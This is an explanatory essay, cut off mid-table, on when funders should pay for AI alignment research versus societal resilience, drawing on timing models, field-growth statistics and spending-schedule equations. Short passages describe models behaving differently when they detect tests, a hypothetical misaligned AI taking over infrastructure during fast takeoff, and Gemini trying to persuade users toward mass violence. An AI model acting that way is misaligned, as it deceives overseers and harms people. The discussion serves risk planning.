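# When to Spend on AI Safety: Alignment Research Early or Resilience Later

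## The decision, and the terms it is argued in

A philanthropic funder who wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) has to divide money between kinds of protective work, and between the present and later years. Researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, have written about this problem for more than a decade, mostly in essays and mathematical models. The sums at stake are now large. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, was on track to give away $2 billion that year, though roughly half of that was for global health charities. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion.

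Take a funder with 100 million dollars in late 2026, about a twentieth of Coefficient's giving for the year. The funder has four options:

- pay for alignment research now, for instance salaries and computing time for a team that studies why AI models misbehave;
- invest the money and pay for alignment research later, when dangerous systems are close, perhaps buying the work from AI systems instead of people;
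- pay for resilience now, for instance a stockpile of protective masks or a plant that can make vaccines;
- invest the money and pay for resilience later, when it is clearer which threats are real.

Nothing stops the funder from mixing them.

### Two questions run together

People often shorten this choice to "alignment early or resilience later", which combines the questions of what to fund and when to fund it. What to fund depends on how much a dollar lowers the risk, provided the work is ready in time. When to fund it depends on how long the work takes, how much notice there will be, and what the same money will buy in three or five years.

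An argument can settle whether to fund alignment research or resilience without settling when to spend the money, and the reverse is also true. If alignment research takes ten years to produce results, anyone who intends to fund it has a reason to start early. That is no reason to prefer it to vaccines, though, and a slow project with little chance of success is still a poor use of money. If society has almost no defence against engineered pathogens, a funder has a reason to pay for resilience but still doesn't know whether to do so in 2026 or in 2029. The claim that AI systems will soon do research cheaply bears mainly on timing, and it applies to both kinds of work, since cheap research labour could help to design a vaccine as well as to test a model.

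The line between now and later is also less sharp than the four options suggest, because some present spending, such as training people in 2026 to choose grants in 2029, is meant only to improve later spending. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes Will MacAskill, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, treating such spending as a separate category from ordinary giving and investing. (Manifund runs a programme that gives individual grantmakers money to distribute.)

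### The two kinds of work

Alignment research is work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, a team might look for a way to train a model to behave the same whether or not it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

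Resilience means measures that help society withstand or recover from harm done with or by AI. Bengio and colleagues divide it into the abilities to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which allows a firm to spot dangerous sequences and turn away a customer who has used an AI model to plan a weapon. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience more narrowly, as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, assessing possible responses, putting suitable ones in place and measuring whether they work. By that definition, a warehouse of masks is a product of resilience, and the money should go first to the people who would notice that masks were needed. A funder's budget has to cover the masks too, so the wider definition is more useful for the decision.

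Alignment research and resilience work guard against partly different dangers. A model that does what its user intends gives no protection against a user who intends an attack, unless its developers have also made it refuse. DNA screening helps against such a user regardless of the state of alignment research. It is harder to say whether resilience helps much when the attacker is itself an AI system.

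### Lead time, warning and the worth of a later dollar

The lead time of a measure is how long it takes to become useful after someone pays for it. A funder who pays for a doctorate in 2026 gets a trained researcher in about 2030 or 2031, so the lead time is four or five years.

The warning period is the time between clear evidence that the danger is close and the danger itself. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, include a warning period in a mathematical model of how fast funders should spend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work.) They call its start a "fire alarm". The funders then learn exactly when AGI will arrive and spend what they can before it does. In one version they have six months and can spend 10 per cent of their money; in another they have a year and can spend 20 per cent. The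 funder with 100 million dollars would therefore spend 10 or 20 million and still hold the rest when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer assumed these percentages rather than measuring them, and real evidence is unlikely to give an exact date. Still, the example shows that a warning is useful only to the extent that a funder can act on it.

The basic test for delay is whether a measure's lead time is shorter than the warning period. If it is, a funder can safely wait for the alarm before paying for the measure. Otherwise, the funder must pay for it beforehand or go without.

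Field-building is spending that recruits and trains people or founds organisations, so that more work gets done later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that an early hour spent on building a movement "could very well" produce a hundred hours of work later. He adds that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Field-building is also slow to produce results. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt points out that encouraging people towards careers in AI safety could take decades to have an effect, which is no use if the AI in question comes first.

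The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a funder counts later results for less, including the chance that they never matter. Cook and Corlouer set it at 2 per cent, mostly to allow for some other catastrophe making the work pointless. At that rate a good outcome with AGI in 2100 is worth 21 per cent of the same outcome in 2022, because

e^(−0.02 × 78) ≈ 0.21.

Over three years the same rate takes off only about 6 per cent, so if the danger lies within this decade, it barely affects the decision. Some writers use "discount rate" for something much larger. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the discount rate on spending "extremely high" because a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, as election campaigns end, governments settle their policies, and young people commit themselves to careers. These opportunities close on particular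 dates, so it is better to list them individually than to combine them into a yearly percentage.

Diminishing returns means that each further dollar spent on the same thing achieves less than the one before. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's spending on research makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast (2 to the power 0.3). If so, the whole field would get about 1.6 times as much research by spreading a fixed sum evenly over two years instead of spending it in one, leaving aside interest and the ageing of old results. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason against both a last-minute rush and spending everything in 2026.

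Cotton-Barratt uses a different rule for problems of unknown difficulty. The value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will receive before the solution is needed. A dollar would then do ten times as much for a problem that will attract 100 million dollars in total as for one that will attract a billion. Under this rule, a funder has to guess what everyone else will spend in order to judge a grant.

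### Is alignment slow and resilience fast?

Spending on alignment early and resilience later assumes that research takes a long time to produce results, while protective measures can be ordered when they are needed. This is true of some measures. A software company can write a patch for a known flaw in days, although the patch helps only once people install it. But a vaccine plant takes years to build and license. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, gives pilot factories and trials of crops under simulated nuclear winter as two more slow cases. Measured lead times vary a good deal among resilience measures, so the label "resilience" does not predict how long a given measure will take.

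The other half of the assumption, that alignment research has to start early, is just as uncertain. New alignment researchers take years to train, and some research has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning many stages that must be finished in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra money does little to speed up such work. But a funder may soon be able to buy AI labour, research done by AI systems and paid for as computing time, within an hour of deciding to. *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, includes the claim that AI able to stand in fully for human workers would remove the hiring bottleneck that makes organisations so hard to expand. If so, alignment research could become the work that funders buy at short notice. MacAskill has a worry about his own case,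 that giving money well at scale may depend on learning from real-world events one after another, which more AI labour can't speed up.

A single measure can include both kinds of lead time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses drug discovery as an example of early effort that may be wasted. (An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research.) If AI soon speeds up the search for drug candidates, searching by hand today helps only until that AI arrives. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the factory that makes the drug, so a funder worried about pandemics might sensibly delay paying for a medicine's design but pay for the factory now.

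Delaying safety research leaves people exposed to the hazards that come before it, even where later labour is better. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast to develop AI, describes this trade-off for a developer who can pause to do the research. Stronger models make a later pause more productive, and the knowledge gained has less time to go out of date. A funder choosing when to make a grant faces much the same trade-off.

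### Sudden and gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it may take weeks or decades. A takeoff of weeks is the hardest case for a funder. In one scenario, a company has an AI system that does AI research as well as its own staff, and it sets the system to design a successor. Each successor is better at designing the next, so the process speeds up, and within weeks the company is running a system that nobody there can check. In this scenario, training has also gone wrong in a way that tests did not reveal, so the system pursues an aim its developers never intended. It takes over computers, money and infrastructure all at once, before people outside the company know that anything has changed.

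Here the warning period is close to zero, so both of the "later" options fail because there is no time to spend the money. Resilience bought in advance is doubtful too. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control "either extremely costly or impossible" to regain, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between those two cases. Hardened software and emergency plans might keep control recoverable, but they can't help once it is impossible to regain. That leaves alignment research funded in advance, though a funder in 2026 cannot know whether this is the future to prepare for, since a takeover of this kind would give little warning.

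In a gradual takeoff, the same climb takes years or decades. Weaker systems come first, some of them do harm, and companies, governments and funders have time to react and see which measures worked. Intermediate speeds are also possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had all arrived within ten years. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. They stress that people, elections and slow experiments would not speed up to match. At that pace, a vaccine plant that took five years to build would open after half a century's worth of technical change.

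The speed of takeoff differs from the speed at which people lose control. AI might improve slowly for twenty years and a takeover still happen in an afternoon. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates the "decisive" catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, from the "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. The literature survey in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods, adds that people may also lose control passively, when they stop exercising real oversight without any AI system working against them. Resilience helps most where harm accumulates, because there is something to repair and time to repair it.

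### The positions

Ord would spend the early years on training, organising and choosing a direction, and leave most direct research on particular risks until later. Cotton-Barratt argues that earlier work is better, all else being equal, and that scenarios in which AI comes soon may deserve more effort than they get, even if they are unlikely. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded from their model that funders should collectively spend at least 5 per cent of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent.

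In the Forethought conversation, MacAskill and Davidson argue for holding most philanthropic money until the intelligence explosion, though they think the case is much weaker for small donors. Manifund replied in August 2026 that a large donor should give away 30 to 50 per cent by the end of 2029, where a draft of MacAskill's had suggested 5 per cent. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter on pilot factories wants resilience well before AGI, arguing that the risks of nuclear war and pandemics rise sharply as AGI gets close. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* says the best answer is likely a mixture of work aimed at different dates. It is a short overview of existential risks in general and takes its examples from climate change and asteroids.

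## The case for funding alignment research early

Ord wrote in 2014 about labour, but his reasoning also applies to money because research grants mostly buy labour. He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and where effort would help. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk mattered more, that the danger lay in a different part of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She could not have known this in advance, but she would have achieved more by working later with better information.

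Four considerations favour acting early. Course setting means working out which direction a field should take and moving it there; the sooner this happens, the less effort goes into the wrong subject. Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill, influence or organisation that need little upkeep, such as a degree, which benefits a person for longer if they take it early in their career. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord expects invested money to grow by a few per cent a year after inflation, and thinks recruitment could grow at double-digit rates until the people who are easiest to persuade have joined. Serial depth, the need to do some research in stages, is the consideration he is least sure about. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, which is a weak reason to start decades ahead.

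Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that early labour spent on growing the field or setting its direction is worth ten times as much. If he is measuring both against research done later, the two uses of early labour differ in value by more than a factor of a hundred. He offers no data for these guesses. Because of these estimates, he would put off most object-level research (work on the risk itself) for a decade. He would still allow some early research to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect, and to give donors and recruits something concrete to support.

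All of this depends on how far away the danger is. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, so he had 25 to 35 years to plan for. In March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he put his own median for transformative AI at 2038, and he repeated it in an August interview with Robert Wiblin. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, so the two dates don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the expected date has hardly moved in twelve years, and the decade Ord wanted to give to growth and direction ended in 2024. By his own timetable, a larger share of the money should now go to research.

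### Why an extra dollar does less on a crowded problem

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report adds uncertainty about the date. Its inverse-proportion rule for the value of extra work follows from uncertainty about how hard a problem is.

Suppose that solving a problem might take anything from 1 million to 1 billion dollars, and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. There is then a one in three chance that the problem needs between 1 and 10 million, the same for 10 to 100 million, and the same for 100 million to 1 billion. If everyone together spends x million dollars, the chance of success is

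P(x) = ln x / ln 1000.

This is a straight line when effort is on a logarithmic scale. The gain from a little more spending is the slope of P:

dP/dx = 1 / (x ln 1000) ≈ 0.145 / x.

One more million dollars adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success when 10 million is already committed, but about 0.14 points when 100 million is. The gain is roughly a constant divided by the money already committed, and the constant halves if the range of plausible difficulty spans twice as many orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt leaves the constant out of his main comparison because it is unlikely to differ much between two problems.

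The x in this rule is the total that everyone will spend before the solution is needed. If everyone knew that AI would arrive in 2040, a dollar spent in 2026 and a dollar spent in 2039 would add equally to that total, and the rule would give no reason to hurry. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Ord's Global Priorities Project essay makes a similar point, that whoever does the easiest work first leaves less of it for others, so being early brings no advantage in itself. Spending early has an advantage because the date is uncertain. AI might arrive in 2030, in which case only money spent by then can help, and that money adds to a small total.

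### Soon against later

Cotton-Barratt compares work that helps if human-level AI comes soon, within 20 years of 2015, with work that helps if it comes later, in the fifty years after that. In his first model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do. The value of soon work (S) relative to later work (L) is then a product of three ratios:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

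Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant present work will prove to be (Ord's nearsightedness), and r is the total work each problem will receive. The last ratio is inverted because an extra dollar is worth less on a problem that will receive more work.

The second model goes to the opposite extreme and lets work breed more work. Say that people have put 50 million dollars into a problem and a funder adds half a million. The total is now 1 per cent higher, and if each year's work grows out of what came before, it stays 1 per cent higher in 2030 and in 2060. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra 1 per cent adds the same amount to the chance of success at any date. What counts is how large the new money is compared with h, the work already done:

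v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied the numbers. They discussed the likelihoods before estimating them, but estimated the other numbers without discussion.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | likelihood of AI soon and later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
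| n(S)/n(L) | relevance of present work | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | total work, later and soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | work already done, later and soon | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the median values, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to lie between the two.

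The inputs are too uncertain to show which option is better. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates might reverse the answer, and that a different rule for diminishing returns could change it substantially. The second model also omits the relevance of present work. Including the median of 1.5 for that factor gives 0.99, which is almost a tie.

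Cotton-Barratt drew modest conclusions from the models. Neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so a very good opportunity in one is often worth more than a typical one in the other. Work on the later problem is useful mainly because it attracts more work, which fits Ord's advice. Cotton-Barratt says the models only weakly support his call for more effort on early AI.

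### When "soon" means a few years

The window that Cotton-Barratt called soon closes in 2035, and eleven of its twenty years have passed. Suppose that soon now means by 2031.

Ord gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, which is close to the 2015 median even though the window is only a quarter as long. Shorter forecasts raise the ratio much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives probabilities that Ord converts into a 28 per cent chance during the current US presidential term and 35 per cent during the next. Together they give a 63 per cent chance by January 2033, a ratio of 1.7.

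Work done now should also be more relevant if AI comes soon. The blog Multiplier pointed out in 2026 that in that case people can already name the likely companies and countries, the general techniques and the political leaders involved. It is less certain how much more work the problem will receive if AI comes later. To allow for both neglect and relevance, Multiplier gives work that brings benefits before 2029 three times the weight of work that brings them from 2029 to 2036. It takes this figure from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits that the figure may be quite wrong.

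With Ord's 0.25 and the other 2015 medians unchanged, the first model gives a ratio of 3.75 in favour of spending soon. Replacing those two medians with Multiplier's weight of 3 lowers the ratio to 0.75, which favours spending later. Whether the model favours spending soon or later can therefore depend on how fast a funder expects other people's spending to grow.

The second model works poorly if dangerous AI is only a few years away, because early work needs time to attract more work. A student who takes two years to train would have no time to train anyone else before a danger three years away. If AI will arrive very soon, grants have to fund people who can already do the research.

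In the rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Direct work does best at the short end of that range, and funding at the long end. Forethought expects a shortage of people on short timelines and doubts that projects could quickly absorb tens of billions of dollars. This doubt applies less to a funder with 100 million dollars.

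### What a recruit is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant can either pay for one year of an experienced researcher's work now or train a recruit who becomes useful after two years and whose salary other people then pay. If dangerous AI arrives in T years, the research grant yields one researcher-year and the training grant yields T − 2. Training therefore yields more only if dangerous AI is more than three years away. At five years it yields three researcher-years, and at twelve, the time until Ord's median, it yields ten. This gain is field-building leverage, and it depends on other people paying the salaries.

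Nobody knows T, so suppose it is equally likely to be two years or ten. On average, the recruit yields four researcher-years and the research grant yields one. But under the 1/x rule, a year of research is worth more where less work gets done. If research is w times as valuable in the two-year case, the research grant is worth 0.5w + 0.5 and the recruit is still worth 4, so the research grant is worth more when w exceeds 7. The median guess in 2015 was that a later problem would get ten times as much work as one that came soon. That ratio would be enough to favor the research grant, though the guess was about much longer periods.

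Real recruits also add less to the field than those in the illustration, because some leave and some would have joined anyway. MATS, a twelve-week programme that gives new AI safety researchers a mentor and funding, reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. It asked fellows from the winter of 2023–24 what they might otherwise have done, allowing more than one answer, and 24 per cent named independent alignment research without a mentor, while 21 per cent named a job at a technology company outside alignment. If 80 per cent of recruits stay and half of those would have come regardless, each trainee adds only 0.4 of a researcher, and the break-even point moves from three years to four and a half.

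Multiplier considers a similar choice for a single career. Someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that makes them 40 per cent more effective until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. Multiplier then spreads the important decisions about AI over time, using the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough figures of 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent from 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent from 2033 to 2036, and the rest afterwards. On these figures, the degree wins by 63 to 60, counting the years to 2036. But if the years before 2029 are weighted by three and those after 2036 by a third, starting work at once wins by about 87 to 60, so the choice depends heavily on the weight given to the next two years.

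Ord still sees a strong case for slow projects. If a project takes five years and there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the project keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once this risk is included. He also accepts that direct work on safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

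### A larger field with too few seniors

The safety field has grown quickly but is still small. An analyst counted the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff at AI safety organisations in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical researchers went from about 300 to 600. A curve fitted to the technical data gives growth of 21 per cent a year, which doubles the number about every three and a half years. The curve probably understates the growth, because the analyst assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the year it was founded. The totals are also rough. A member of one Berkeley group objected that the list gave it 10 people when it had about 18, and many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Any of these totals is tiny compared with the industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, remarked that the people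 working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Publications have grown faster than staff. Another team used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three major machine learning conferences since 2019, judging each by its title and abstract. It labelled 9 papers as AI safety in 2019, or 0.3 per cent, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3 per cent, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the team could check. These counts fit two explanations. Most of the growth may owe little to safety funders, in which case field-building has less leverage than its supporters claim. Or early grants may have given the subject the academic respectability that Ord hoped would draw in the mainstream.

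The new work is also unevenly spread across topics. The team found 657 papers on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) but only 9 on control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Safety researchers publish a lot outside conferences, so the true gap is smaller. Even so, under the 1/x rule, a dollar spent on a topic with few researchers may do much more than the size of the whole field suggests.

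AI safety has plenty of junior recruits but too few people to supervise them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, three to four times the number of technical staff counted in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations with money to hire were turning juniors away because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality falls. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, but its evidence comes largely from a co-director of MATS, so the two findings aren't independent.

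A grant for one more fellow may do little if nobody has time to supervise them, while a grant for a research manager could help several existing fellows do useful work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants and still go unfilled, because the best candidate is often far ahead of the next. A programme that finds one exceptional person may therefore achieve more than a programme that trains twenty adequate people.

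### How long people take to become useful

Alumni surveys give a rough idea of the lead time. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS (2026) asked former fellows whether they had published anything since the programme. Among respondents whose latest cohort was summer 2025, which had just ended or was still under way, 12 of 33 had. So had 22 of 30 from the previous winter and all ten from the winter of 2023–24. Most respondents had therefore published within about half a year of finishing. The groups are small, however, and successful alumni are more likely to answer such a survey. MATS had earlier reported that in one group of 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension after the main programme, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

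A first paper written with a mentor doesn't make someone an independent researcher. The hiring managers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to tell who can work alone and who does well only under close supervision. They also expected less demand within two to five years for juniors who mainly carry out experiments, as AI takes over more of that work. Someone who starts training in 2026 might finish just as demand for their skills falls. The illustration's two-year lead time is between the roughly nine months a MATS fellow needs to produce a first paper and the four or five years a doctorate takes.

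Organisations can grow quickly once they have founders. Of the 70 technical entries in the 2025 staff count, 30 date from 2023 or later and account for more than a third of the staff. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, both began in 2023 and had about 31 and 19 people two years later. The count leaves out any attempt that failed too early to be noticed, and staff numbers are weak evidence of the quality of an organisation's work.

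An existing team can turn money into results much faster than a new one. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) describes how a team at the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether AI models would try to talk users into harmful beliefs. Google's Gemini tried to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge then gave the team 500,000 dollars for further tests and another group 200,000 dollars for a six-month project, both to help the European Union's AI Office before it gained enforcement powers in August 2026. This kind of work takes months, provided that somebody funded the team years earlier.

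### What a late donor cannot buy

The LessWrong post *We need unhobbled donors* lists three things that a donor in 2028 or 2029 may be unable to buy. The first is experienced people. Recruits need time to get their bearings before doing useful work, so each year of delay leaves fewer who can contribute in time. The second is credibility, because organisations need years to build a track record and earn the trust of officials, journalists and AI companies, and a large donation doesn't shorten that. The third is early political influence. According to the post, the American midterm elections and the Trump administration's unsettled position on AI make 2026 the year that shapes what candidates campaign on in 2028. The people who first define the terms of a debate also have an advantage over those who join later.

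The writer works in AI safety communications, policy and field-building, and so has a professional interest in the conclusion. The writer claims to be highly confident that donors should give sooner, but less confident about how much difference it makes. Political openings, which close on known dates, are the most convincing of the three reasons. Founders Pledge used the same reasoning when it gave 100,000 dollars to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. It believed that defending them now would cost far less than rebuilding them later. But this mostly supports early spending on policy, which a funder could pay for while holding back the money for technical research.

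The argument about people has better evidence. Hiring managers report a shortage of senior researchers, who take years to develop. This is a reason to pay now to turn junior researchers into senior ones, which costs more per person than admitting another class of fellows.

The post goes further and claims that giving too early loses little compared with giving too late. Ord's nearsightedness argument contradicts this. If early research really loses nine-tenths of its value, then giving early wastes most of the money, at least when it funds research on a problem that nobody can yet see clearly.

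### Research aimed at the wrong systems

Alignment researchers in 2014 could not have tested their ideas on anything like the systems of 2026. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the design these models are built on. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he thinks the technology may have changed as much again and different companies may be in the lead. He writes that someone planning for that case should be less excited about methods that depend on the details of today's world.

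The objection applies most strongly to research meant for distant systems. Multiplier identifies two handicaps of such work: more people will be working on the problem by the time it matters, and the researcher has to guess what the technology will look like. A master's degree, by contrast, is still useful if AI turns out to work differently. Research on current models has neither handicap if AI comes soon, and some of it may carry over if AI comes late. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Broad Timelines* claims that work focused on short timelines usually transfers well to longer ones, and that work focused on long timelines tends to transfer less well to shorter ones. The commenter is judging from experience and cites no study of past research.

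Researchers may carry over to later problems more than their results do. Forethought points out that direct work on near-term scenarios builds a research community that can move to other problems if AI takes longer. One early commenter on Ord's essay argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. The commenter also thought that researchers learn things from a concrete project that they could not learn from planning. If so, part of the money spent on the wrong system still buys something useful, and Ord's tenfold penalty is too harsh for work that also trains people.

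Some unfinished research may also remain useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda gives future AI researchers a direction to follow, so they rely less on their own judgement. This helps only if those AI systems are trustworthy enough to continue the work.

Hindsight also makes early work look worse than it was. Cotton-Barratt considers a hypothetical 1 per cent chance that AI arrives soon. In most of the other 99 per cent of cases, people will later conclude that the real chance was close to zero and that preparing for it was a waste of time. He thought this discouraged researchers from doing such work, and that funders should correct for it. He also warned that if researchers sound certain about an early date, people may stop listening to the field when the date passes.

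The objection is therefore much stronger against some early grants than others. A theory of how to align systems that nobody expects before 2040 could easily be about the wrong thing. This is less likely for a team that studies current models and is led by someone who can also train new researchers. If the team's subject becomes obsolete, its members can move to another.

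## What models of the best spending schedule find

Cotton-Barratt's models compare the value of work on two problems, but they don't yield a yearly budget. A model that does has to track what money earns while invested, what it buys, and how much of that is still useful when AGI arrives. In 2022 Cook and Corlouer built such a model for all donors concerned about AI risk, taken together. Earlier estimates, which ignored the arrival date of AGI, had put the best spending rate at just over 1 per cent of capital a year.

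### Money, research and influence

In the model, a single funder divides money each year between research, influence and savings. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers, and safe AI models that the funder's side controls. Influence is the degree of control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or legislation.

Savings, M, grow at the rate r and shrink with spending on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I:

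dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I.

The funder starts with 4 billion dollars in 2022. The money grows by 20 per cent a year at first, partly because new donors were joining, and growth slows over about ten years towards 8.5 per cent, roughly the historical return on American shares.

With the default inputs, the stock of research, R, follows

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R,

with money in millions of dollars. The exponent of 0.3 produces the diminishing returns described earlier, so 100 million dollars in a year adds 4.0 units of research and 200 million adds only 4.9. The last term is ageing: about 3 per cent of the stock goes out of date each year.

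Influence, I, is harder to buy and to keep:

dI/dt = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I.

The exponent of 0.2 means that doubling a year's spending on influence raises the yield by only 15 per cent. Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, since it can be lost when, for instance, a company whose managers trust the funder falls behind its rivals. The first term includes I because existing influence makes new influence cheaper. The factor c allows for competition. Cook and Corlouer guess that in 2022 a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2 per cent as much.

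Preparedness, S, combines the two stocks:

S = (0.6·R^0.3 + 0.4·I^0.3)^(1/0.3).

A funder with 20 units of each has a preparedness of 20. One with 40 units of research and no influence has only about 7, because somebody has to persuade the developers to use the research. The chance that AGI goes well, Q, then rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of AGI going well, and l sets how steep the curve is. In Cook and Corlouer's easy case, AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25 per cent chance of going well, and preparedness must rise by about 5.5 units to make the chance even. The medium case starts at 10 per cent and needs a rise of 22 units, and the hard case starts at 4 per cent and needs 64. Their page prints the formula without the "1 /", which would give probabilities above 1 that fall as preparedness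 rises. This looks like a misprint, because a simplified version on the same page has the fraction.

The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model averages over dates:

U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−0.02t) dt.

p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and the exponential applies the 2 per cent discount rate. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 and in 2040, and a schedule gives a 20 per cent chance of success in 2030 and a 50 per cent chance in 2040. Then U = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.70 ≈ 0.26. The best schedule is the one with the highest U.

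### How optimal control finds the schedule

Spending in one year changes what the funder can do in every later year, so the best amount for 2022 depends on the plan for the years after it. Optimal control, the branch of mathematics for such problems, assigns each stock a value at each date, equal to the amount by which one more unit at that date would raise U. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research adds exactly as much value by this measure as it would if saved, and the same is true for influence.

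When savings grow by 20 per cent a year, a dollar saved in 2022 becomes 1.20 dollars in 2023, so under the best schedule the last dollar spent in 2022 does as much good as 1.20 dollars spent a year later. If a funder spends more than this in 2022, diminishing returns mean the extra money would do more good if saved. If it spends less, the cheapest research goes unfunded and AGI might arrive before the savings are spent. The funder must spend everything by the end of the period, since leftover money adds nothing to U.

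The equations are too complex to solve by hand, so a computer starts from a trial schedule and adjusts it until it meets the conditions at every date. The result can be better than similar schedules without being the best overall, and Cook and Corlouer warn that their method doesn't always find the best one.

### The rates it produces

The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over a schedule that spends 4 per cent a year for ever, split equally between research and influence.

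| Difficulty | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
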